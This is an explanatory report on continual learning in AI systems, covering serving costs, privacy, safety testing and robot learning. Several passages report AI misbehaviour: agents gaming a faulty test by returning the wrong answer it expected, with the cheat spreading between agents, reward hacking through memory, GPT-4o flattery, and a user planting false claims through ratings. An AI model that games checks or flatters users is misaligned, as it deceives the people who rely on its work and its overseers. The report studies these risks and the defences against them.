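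A model could grade its own work instead, but Greenblatt's concern about self-checking applies, since training would favor any error that made the grades too generous. Agents can also chase rewards without any change to their weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents with a memory of earlier experiences began reward hacking during use, including in a medical scenario. None of the models behaved unsafely in that test when they had no memory.

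Composer's users now usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. These agents would get less feedback, but it may be clearer because the user can judge a finished piece of work. The developer would then have to work out which of the agent's decisions over those hours led to the user's judgment.

### The price of personal weights

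If the editor's assistant learns by changing its weights, somebody has to run those weights. AI companies keep costs down by serving many users together in a batch. To produce the next token for everyone in the batch, the processors read the weights from memory once, then do the arithmetic for each user. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, the head of a chip company explains how large an efficient batch has to be. If B is the number of sequences (conversations or agent sessions) in the batch, then:

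reading time = total weights ÷ reading speed

arithmetic time = B × active weights ÷ arithmetic speed

The active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only some of their weights each time. In a small batch, the processors spend most of their time waiting for the weights to arrive. They stop waiting when the two times are equal, which happens at:

B = (arithmetic speed ÷ reading speed) × (total weights ÷ active weights)

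The first ratio is about 300 on most of the processors that AI companies use. For the second, Pope assumes that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 uses one-eighth of its specialized parts for each token. This gives a batch of 300 × 8 = 2,400, the figure Patel uses in his predictions about continual learning. That figure is probably too low, because Pope also says the model has 700 billion weights, 37 billion of them active, which gives a batch of about 5,700. He adds that companies often use two or three times the theoretical minimum.

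A private set of weights serves only one person, so its batch size is one. The processors still have to read all the weights for every token, so by this formula each token costs 2,400 times as much as in an efficient batch. The real difference is smaller because the processors also have to read each user's own context, which batching doesn't reduce. Pope says serving users separately can be a thousand times worse, while Patel says the penalty for one person might be 100 times or more.

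A large organization can avoid the penalty by filling a batch itself. For example, if 800 employees each kept three agents running, the company would have 2,400 sequences. A freelance editor with one conversation open could not fill a batch.

Low-rank adapters reduce the cost because everyone can share the main weights, which the processors read once before reading each user's adapter. But the adapters also take time to read. If each has 0.4% as many weights as the model, 2,400 different adapters together are 9.6 times the size of the model, so reading everything takes about ten times as long as reading the main weights alone. With adapters a tenth of that size, it takes only about twice as long. Personal adapters are therefore affordable if they are very small, and small adapters may be enough for a magazine's house style. If a year's experience requires changes throughout the model, private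 weights will mostly be for large organizations, as Patel expects.

### Customers' secrets and other people's lessons

AI companies have a strong reason to combine what their models learn from different customers. Patel expects a model with more users to improve faster and attract still more users. He predicts that these companies will offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and may refuse to sell their best models to those who don't. Customers would find it harder to leave, because switching to another company's model would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement.

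Combining lessons creates a privacy problem. If the assistant helps edit an unpublished investigation, it may learn useful lessons about structure along with the name of a confidential source. An adapter that only the magazine uses keeps both inside the magazine. If the company instead trains the shared weights on the same material, a stranger might get the model to reveal the name, and the company couldn't delete the name from the weights the way it could delete a note.

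Some users will also try to teach the model something false or harmful. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single ordinary user could plant lasting false claims in a small language model by rating its responses. A company can limit how much any one person influences the shared weights, or ignore feedback that differs sharply from other users'. But those defenses also block legitimate lessons, such as the editor's rule that agency photos need a credit and staff photos don't, which is unusual and taught by only one customer. Keeping such lessons in that customer's notes or adapter limits the damage from any that are wrong, but it also prevents other customers from benefiting from the rest.

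### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers and government institutes normally test a model before its release, assuming that people will use the same model that passed the tests. Yejin Choi warned about this assumption at Davos. Transformer quotes her as saying that machine learning students are taught that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". A model that learns during use mixes them all the time.

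In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) adds that current safety tests cost too much to repeat constantly. She imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates once a minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Repeating the same tests could also teach the models to pass them without becoming any safer.

A model can change for the worse even if everyone using it means well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses a request, and a user who then explains that the request is for legitimate security work. Most such users are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies the user. After thousands of conversations, it refuses much less often than it did during testing.

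Fine-tuning provides evidence of such side effects. Chan cites a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that training on harmless, widely used data could weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, mentions a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it talk about goblins more often. It also cites experiments in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave more widely. In all of these cases, developers or researchers trained the model deliberately and for a limited time, so the results don't show how quickly side effects would build up in a model that learned from its work every day.

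Learning through notes has side effects too. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household saved experiences only from harmless tasks, yet attempts to make them do something harmful soon succeeded more often. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps they kept getting less safe.

### Values that drift or spread

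Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, worry that an agent's goals and values could change along with its skills. They describe three ways this might happen:

- **Bad incentives at work.** A developer can choose training tasks carefully, but a model that learns on the job also learns from whatever its employer rewards. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and AI agents might do the same.
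- **Reflection.** An agent may notice that two of its aims conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and decide which matters more. A chatbot without memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but a continual learner could keep it.
- **Spread between copies.** If many copies share a memory or the same weight updates, one copy's new values could reach the others. Values that favor gaining influence would be especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to influence other copies.

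Researchers disagree about whether agents that keep learning will change their goals. In a small survey of people working on AI safety, eight of nine expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected the first agents capable of transforming the economy to change their goals significantly as a result.

There is better evidence that behavior can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

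Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

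The models' weights never changed, so the agents picked up the cheat from their context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the habit seems to have been lost in the short notes, as useful discoveries were in Liu's experiments. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on their second problem.

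Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it never copied the cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. In one experiment, a single cheater whose work had no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

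These results cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is also unknown whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a model's training data, which could happen if a company trained its model on every session marked as successful.

### Checking updates and undoing them

A model doesn't have to use a new lesson immediately. The company can collect a few hours of lessons, train a new version, test it and release it to a small group of users first. It can also keep the old version and restore it if something goes wrong, which nobody can do with an employee who picks up a bad habit. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully roll back an update to GPT-4o.

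The GPT-4o case also shows how such checks can fail. OpenAI had tested the update and tried it on a small group of users, but had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the test results looked good. Restoring an old version also removes anything useful the model has learned since, unless the company can separate it from what the model should not have learned.

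Subramani and colleagues see benefits for safety as well. If an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody anticipated, its developer could quickly retrain it to handle that situation, which might work better than adding another instruction. They suggest that developers could also add a little training in good character every day, and that an agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better. But they warn that a method that teaches new skills well might not correct values as well.

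Preventing catastrophic forgetting would help with part of the safety problem, because new lessons would no longer erase a model's safety training. But the model would also keep bad lessons, and it could learn to make exceptions to rules it still remembers. Chan suggests looking for ways to protect a model's central values while allowing its other beliefs to change.

Tests that use fewer resources could reduce the need for full examinations. Chan mentions small programs that monitor a model's internal activity during use, and tests of behavior that should stay the same as the model learns. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even after the laws change. She doesn't think these methods would be enough, and nobody had yet applied them to continual learning when she gave the talk.

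Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a model tends to change as it learns. Before release, testers would put many copies through long periods of simulated use, pausing their learning at intervals to measure their abilities and behavior. They would use the results to train a monitor to predict how a model in real use will change, and the company could pause or reverse the model's learning if the monitor predicted a bad change. This could fail as long-range weather forecasts do, because two copies with almost identical experiences might end up behaving very differently. Only experiments can show how often that happens, and the researchers recommend starting with systems that already learn through context and notes.

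### Periodic inspections

Patel argues that if a model changes every day, there is no longer a reason to treat the moment between training and release as special. He thinks governments that want to check AI companies should inspect them every month or quarter, and that locking in rules now would be a mistake because the technology may soon work differently. Medicine offers a partial precedent. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite researchers who recommend that medical devices that keep learning be monitored and given standard tests after approval.

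Periodic inspections would catch slow drift that a single test before release can't, but they would miss a lot on their own. A model updated every five hours would go through about 430 versions in a quarter. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o four days after its release began, so a quarterly inspection would probably have missed the whole episode. The Oxford essay's proposals would fill some of the gaps. Companies would keep detailed records of what their models learned, and a model that moved too far from its tested state would automatically be retested. Testing before release would still be worthwhile, because a model can be dangerous on its first day.

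Companies may avoid some of these problems by keeping their most adaptable models to themselves. Subramani and colleagues think it plausible that developers will let such models learn freely only inside the company or with trusted partners, and release fixed copies after testing them. Patel expects competition to push the other way. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it to the public in June 2026. If models learned mainly from their users, a similar delay would give a competitor's model four months of experience that Anthropic's wouldn't get.

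## Can a robot be taught to fold laundry the way a child is?

A household robot would also have to learn on the job, because families clean, store and fold things differently. A parent can show a small child how the family folds its towels and see some improvement the same afternoon. To get a robot to fold them, a company usually collects a lot of data and trains a model. In *Teaching robots*, an article from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Radcliffe and Green (2026) write that people often compare teaching a robot to teaching a toddler.

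In December 2025, Patel argued that because AI doesn't learn as people do, companies have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. He didn't claim that toddlers can fold a shirt, and most can't, but in the same essay he doubted that AI systems could invent AGI while lacking the basic learning abilities of children.

### What small children learn from watching

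In a 1988 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-old infants watched an adult lean forward and light up a panel by touching it with their forehead. The adult did this three times in about 20 seconds, and the infants had no chance to try it. A week later, two-thirds of them touched the panel with their foreheads, while none of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration did. In 1995, Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart. The infants usually pulled it apart, so they had copied the adult's goal and not just the movement.

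These actions were physically easy for the children. Folding a shirt requires both hands to do different things at once, which takes much longer to learn. Montessori schools typically start children of about three on small cloths with stitched lines that show where to fold.

By that age, children have had a lot of practice moving. Karen Adolph and colleagues found in 2012 that toddlers took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times per hour of free play. A child awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 13,000 hours by the third birthday, and has spent many of them pulling, dropping and squashing things. A demonstration therefore only has to show the child how to use abilities it already has. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey of the field. A robot may already be able to move but still need a demonstration of what to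 do.

### Why cloth is hard

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. When the company Physical Intelligence released its first general robot model, π0, in 2024, it paraphrased the paradox by listing chess among the easy problems for AI and folding a shirt among the hardest engineering problems.

Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, but a shirt needs many more because it has no fixed shape. Engineers sometimes model cloth as a grid of small masses joined by springs, and even a coarse grid of 20 by 20 masses needs 1,200 numbers, three for the position of each mass. Pulling on one point of the shirt also moves many others, and a robot's camera can't see most of a crumpled shirt.

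Fabrics also vary in weight and stretch. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains that people can guess these properties at a glance, while a robot may have to handle the cloth first. Many older robots picked up one point of the cloth and moved it along a path fixed in advance, even if the cloth bunched up on the way. A 2024 study tested such a robot on folding a rectangular cloth in half. The score was the area where the halves overlapped divided by the total area they covered, so a perfect fold would score 1. The robot scored 0.41, meaning that only about 58% of each half lay against the other. AdaFold, a method that checks the cloth and adjusts the path during the fold, scored 0.83, or about 91%.

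### How robots learned to fold

Robots usually learn to fold from teleoperation, in which a person controls the arms remotely while a computer records the movements and the camera images. A vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements, then learns to reproduce what the operator did. One such model, π0, trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. It was built on a model that had learned from pictures and text, so it didn't need robot data to learn what a shirt is.

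A robot that copies people can still be slow and make mistakes that the operators never made. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes Recap, Physical Intelligence's method for improving a robot through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A second network watches each attempt and estimates how much longer the job will take. Recap uses these estimates to judge the robot's actions:

advantage = time expected before − (time used since + time expected now)

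Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 100 seconds to fold. If ten seconds later it predicts another 70 seconds, the advantage is 100 − (10 + 70) = 20 seconds. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 110 seconds, the advantage is −20 seconds. Recap labels each action as positive or negative and trains the model on both. Once the robot is deployed, the system gives the model the "positive" label, so it chooses actions it has learned to associate with good progress.

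In one test, the robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it. The researchers used four robots and collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, or about 17 hours of robot time per round at 200 seconds an attempt. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and over both rounds the number of successful folds per hour rose by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt so that its collar faced up, and it reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts. Button-up shirts were harder. The robot had 500 seconds for each, and its success rate stayed below 90%, although Recap more than doubled its successful folds per hour.

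Recap uses a robot's experience, but not yet in the way a household would want. People reset the scene and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. For each round, the researchers went back to the original pretrained model and trained it on all the data collected so far, because this helped keep it from drifting.

Other researchers have reduced the number of real attempts. In *ReCal-VLA* (2026), a two-armed robot's success rate at folding a T-shirt rose from 58% to 86% after 160 attempts. A second version made only 44 real attempts and practiced the rest in a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. It reached 84%. Each version was tested 50 times, so the second had one fewer success than the first.

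Physical Intelligence (2026) describes robots from its partner Weave that fold paying customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, where remote staff step in when the result isn't presentable. Adding data from Weave's robots to the model's pretraining reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%.

### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He chose them partly because he thought many would require touch or great precision, and he expected robots to need a year or more to manage the hardest. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of them within months, including washing windows, spreading peanut butter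 and using a dog-poop bag. A robot from a rival company, Sunday Robotics, rolled up matched socks.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. The results also fit Sholto Douglas's forecast, quoted in Transformer, that robotics would start working much faster than people expect. But Holson explains that someone first teleoperates the robot through each task hundreds of times. He adds that a robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock is different, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

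Robots have since become less dependent on separate training for every task. *π0.7* (2026) describes a single Physical Intelligence model that folds laundry as reliably as the versions specially trained with Recap, and sometimes faster. Without further training, it roughly matched specialist models at some of Holson's challenges, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

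### From folding to being taught to fold

A robot can fold laundry well and still be unable to learn from the people in the house. Huang and colleagues recommend testing for this by changing only the teaching. Suppose one family folds T-shirts in thirds and another rolls them up. A robot that learns from demonstrations should fold the same shirt the way the family it just watched does. It would fail the test if it folded the shirt neatly but in its usual way each time.

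Teaching a robot a new task still usually involves training. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots. But several experiments have tried something closer to showing a child how to do a task.

The most extensive is by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*. Their two-armed robot watches one video of a person doing an unfamiliar task, then attempts it with its weights frozen. The model works in three steps:

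1. It estimates how far the robot has got through the task in the video.
2. It predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next if the robot makes the same progress as the person.
3. It works out the movements that would produce that view.

Matching progress is important because people and robots work at different speeds. If a person folds a towel in 10 seconds and the robot needs 40, after 8 seconds the person has nearly finished while the robot has barely started. The model succeeded 21% of the time when it received the whole video and had to identify the relevant part, compared with 62% with the full method.

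The robot succeeded at least some of the time on each of 50 new tasks. Its 62% success rate is an average over the tasks Chen and colleagues used to compare it with other systems. The best models given a written instruction but no video succeeded about 17% of the time. Preparing the robot for a new task took 29 seconds on average. The best fine-tuned model needed 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task and more than four hours to reach 56%. Its success rate on older tasks also fell to 43% of its earlier level, though replaying old demonstrations during fine-tuning might have prevented much of that loss.

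HOST can also save the video and find it again when the task comes up later, so it keeps the lesson without forgetting older ones. But a child would also improve with practice, and HOST has no mechanism for that, so the robot should be about as clumsy on its hundredth towel as on its first.

Other results are narrower:

- **New positions.** In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), robot hands learned from one human video and succeeded 60% to 85% of the time when objects started and ended in places the video hadn't shown. The competing methods never got above 15%.
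- **Assembling gears.** Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-ICL*, report 80% success for a robot with a recorded demonstration in its context, compared with 40% for another model. The models differed in other ways too, so the demonstration may not explain the whole gap. For unseen tasks in simulation, the researchers still fine-tuned their model on ten demonstrations each.
- **Language models in control.** *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a language model controlled the robot directly. A single demonstration brought no overall improvement.

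Robots can be taught with instructions as well as demonstrations. When Physical Intelligence asked its π0.7 model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The company then used the instructions from several such sessions to train a second model to direct the robot, which could then do the task without a person's help. A household could in principle teach a robot this way without touching its arms. However, the company's blog post *π0.7* (2026) reports that a long search of the training data turned up two recordings of robots closing an air fryer. With so much data, even the developers can't be sure which tasks are new to the model.

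*EmbodiedCLBench* tests whether agents in simulated homes can combine earlier lessons. An agent might practice putting a cup on a table and switching off a lamp, then have to tidy a whole room. Without practice, agents completed 3% to 12% of the harder tasks. After two related practice tasks, they completed 16% to 52%, mainly because they chose fewer impossible actions. Most of the benefit came from the first practice task, and adding more, up to six, brought no consistent improvement. The agents chose each action from a list, so the test measured planning but not the physical skill needed to handle objects such as clothes.

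### Is only the learner missing?

Patel argues that the motors, cameras and grippers on today's robots must already be good enough for useful work, because people can do such work by controlling the robots remotely after very little training. He reasons that an AI that learned like a person could do it too, and concludes that robotics is "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two leaders of Physical Intelligence also name intelligence as the main obstacle, though their company sells the intelligence and not the hardware.

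An experiment with π0.7 supports the part about hardware. Ten expert operators folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms they had never used for this, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. But they averaged 375 hours of experience with other robots, so the experiment doesn't show that beginners could do it. π0.7 had no folding data from those arms either, and it succeeded 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the tilted grip in its training data. In this case the model carried a skill over to a new body about as well as people did, although both already knew how to fold.

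The most common objection to Patel concerns touch. Danica Kragic, a roboticist quoted by Knowable Magazine, points out that human skin senses texture, temperature and moisture. Holson had expected robots to need force sensors for turning keys and spreading peanut butter, but wrist cameras were enough because they showed the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing. Touch still matters when the object is hidden, like keys in a pocket, and Holson says touch sensors are far behind cameras. Chen and colleagues also note that a video doesn't show how hard to press. Patel's argument covers only jobs that people can already do by operating a robot, which leaves out work that depends on touch.

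Safety is a hardware problem that better learning may not solve. A humanoid robot has to move its legs very fast to stop itself from falling, and the moving legs could hurt somebody nearby. It also falls over if it loses power, so Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base.

Patel's claim that data aren't the problem is harder to defend, because data seem to be part of what makes a good learner. HOST could learn from one video only after training on 193,462 recordings of robots doing 229 tasks, along with 5,847 human videos. It did worse at new tasks with less of the robot data, and poorly with none. Variety matters too. π0.7 became much worse at unfamiliar tasks when researchers removed the most varied fifth of its robot data, while removing a random fifth did far less harm.

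The amount of experience a robot learns from may not be very different from a child's. π0's 10,000 hours of training data are fewer than the roughly 13,000 hours a three-year-old has been awake. But operators spent those hours showing robots particular tasks, while a child spends very little time being taught to fold and chooses much of what to try. Patel is probably right that people learn more from each hour.

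## Did continual learning arrive in 2026, as predicted?

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted on the podcast *No Priors* that continual learning would probably be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's blog post about the interview, *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, quotes him without the "probably", which makes the prediction sound more confident than it was. Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so whether the prediction came true depends on what he meant.

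Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said on Big Technology Podcast (2025) that there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was easier than it seemed. The interview came out on July 30, though Transformer dates the remark to August 2025. Amodei said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and then reinforcement learning largely solved it. He mentioned two ways forward. One was a much longer context window, perhaps 100 million words. The other was reinforcement learning with an inner loop, in which an agent learns during a single episode, and an outer loop, in which it learns across episodes.

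He also thought AI could transform the economy without continual learning, because ten million copies of a Nobel-winning biologist who could never read another textbook would still make a lot of discoveries. In early 2026 he told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning in the next year or two.

### Other forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected human-like learning on the job sooner than Patel did. He led the writing of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. The table lists their forecasts and those of others in the debate.

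| Forecast | Made in | What should happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading model trains almost continuously and gets new weights every day | Early 2027 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | End of 2028 (50% chance) |
| Lambert | August 2025 | AI seems to adapt rapidly | 2027 |
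| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About 2035 |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning is probably solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | A single model learns on the job ("a good chance") | 2027 or early 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context are clearly good enough | End of 2026 |

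The predicted dates are so far apart partly because people were forecasting different things. Mowshowitz's forecast required only better notes and better use of them, while Patel's required an AI that learns like a good employee. But Patel and Kokotajlo disagreed about when the same milestone would arrive. Kokotajlo expected AI to become better at programming than the best people and then to speed up research on algorithms, so an invention that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive in 2028. Karpathy predicted a decade, though Transformer also quotes him as saying that continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers away.

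Patel (2025) argued on December 2 that AI companies weren't acting as if continual learning was almost solved. They were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this effort was pointless if models would soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they wouldn't, AGI was not close. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company may want to sell a model with Excel skills this year even if next year's model could learn them on its own, and a model that already knows Excel has less to learn in its first week at work.

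In a small 2026 survey, people working on AI safety disagreed widely about how soon continual learning would arrive. Ten people replied to what the organizers called a fairly low-effort survey. Seven estimated the chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, and their answers spanned 70 percentage points. Five put it below 50%, including three below 30%. One person who said 40% would have said about 65% for working prototypes, even if they were too expensive, unreliable or insecure for wide use. Another expected to wait 10 to 15 years.

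With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks right if "satisfying" means useful memory between sessions, but wrong if it means a general assistant that either changes its weights as one person teaches it or learns a job over months as well as a person does.

### Memory between sessions

Chatbots' memory features and coding agents' files carry information between sessions. Between July and October, the leading models got better at using their own notes, judging by Epoch AI's board game. Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, has proposed a simple method that anyone with a current coding agent can use without fine-tuning: give the agent a long context window, put all useful feedback in its instruction file, and turn any section that gets too long into a skill.

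Learning from context seems to work best for programming. In the early 2026 interview, Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that it was unfamiliar with their code or hadn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming has an unusual advantage because the code is a written record of earlier work. Amodei answered that in that case, the model was getting from its context window what a new engineer might take six months to learn.

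That answer works for programming, but it supports Patel's doubts about jobs with no such record. He said models now did perhaps a 7 out of 10 job of choosing clips from his podcast, but he still couldn't teach them to improve. Amodei himself described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term".

In 2025 Amodei described context windows of a hundred million words, or roughly 130 million tokens, but nothing that long had arrived in commercial products. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens on paid plans, half the size of the window in Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Amodei called longer context an engineering problem, mainly one of storing all the keys and values, and said models work worse at lengths they weren't trained on. Progress in 2026 came more from making better use of the available context.

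Mowshowitz was therefore largely right about the method. But he also expected it to become clear within the year that skills and context were enough, and it didn't. In August, Patel was still arguing that AI couldn't do whole jobs well while it had to rely on text files. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT still too often failed to follow users' preferences.

### Retraining on what users do

Cursor was already retraining a model on its users' behavior before Douglas made his prediction. The model, Cursor Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The difficulty is deciding when to suggest nothing, since a bad suggestion is distracting.

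Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

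0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show nothing when p is lower. The model doesn't need a separate program to filter out bad suggestions.

The training method requires programmers' reactions to the current version's suggestions, so the company has to release each new version before it can continue training. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

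C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the new Tab to September 12, 2025. If Douglas had meant frequent retraining of this kind, he would have been predicting something that had already happened.

In 2026 the practice spread to models that do more. In March, Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle that allows four or five new versions a day of Composer, Cursor's coding agent. That is more frequent than the daily updates in *AI 2027*, but the scenario is about the world's most capable model, and Composer is specialized. SpaceX has since changed Cursor's name to Grok Build, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

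Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) reports that xAI's general-purpose model, Grok 4.20, updates its abilities every week based on how people use it. Elon Musk described this as a way to keep improving the model without a full retraining. This secondhand account is weaker evidence than Cursor's description of its own system. The food-delivery company in *CARE* also retrained its model on failures with customers, but much less often.

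Frequent retraining still doesn't give a user much of what Patel wanted, because all users share the same retrained model. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, so one programmer's rejection of a suggestion has almost no effect on the next version.

### Weights for one customer

A business can already get a model with weights customized for it. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune Gemini models with low-rank adapters, according to Transformer, and Physical Intelligence's test service does something similar for robots. But the customer has to collect the data and arrange the training. This is ordinary fine-tuning, far from an assistant whose weights change within days because a user told it about a mistake.

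Some narrow products come closer. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature called "continual learning", released by the company MVTec in June, that adapts image-recognition software to changing conditions in factories. A factory can show such software a new part and check whether the software recognizes it, while an office assistant has to learn many different things from much vaguer feedback.

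Jackson and colleagues said in March that they were exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work. Cursor could train each version on feedback from its users. This approach would probably suit large companies best, since the method needs a lot of data.

No leading company appears to have released a general assistant that changes its weights for each user during everyday work. In August, Patel still described continual learning as something that didn't work yet. He thought combining different users' weights into one shared model might be harder than updating them for one user. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital, they are aiming for a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. They think the world is far too complex for any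 agent to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows.

One person in the safety survey suggested that companies had held off on introducing continual learning because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control how a model will behave after learning from it. Another respondent thought companies might be closer than outsiders realize, because agents working inside them may already share a lot through code and skill files. Outsiders can't tell from public products whether this is true, but shared files would count as external memory, not as a change to the model's weights.

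### Learning as quickly as a person

Patel's forecast for 2032 sets the clearest standard for learning a whole job. He imagined hiring an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would. In the 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei when he would no longer prefer a person with six months' experience working with him to an AI with the same experience. Amodei guessed that there was about a 50% chance of this happening in one to three years, and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten.

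Amodei expected the AI to learn the job mostly by looking things up. It would watch old interviews, read the audience's comments, study the history of edits and question Patel and his staff. Amodei thought the bigger obstacle was getting models to use a computer reliably. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. His plan would provide much of the background that an editor builds up over time, but Patel's complaint was about getting better at making clips after the first few.

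The best evidence of human-like speed in 2026 comes from games. It includes the results on ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's board game, as well as two long playthroughs of Pokémon. In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which the blog describes as close to a ten-year-old's time.

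The author argues that computation is a fairer measure than time, and that Fable probably learned the game more efficiently than a child would. The estimates are 10¹⁵ operations per second for a child's brain and 4 × 10¹¹ per token for a leading model. On those figures, Fable would have to process 2,500 tokens per second to use as much computation as the child.

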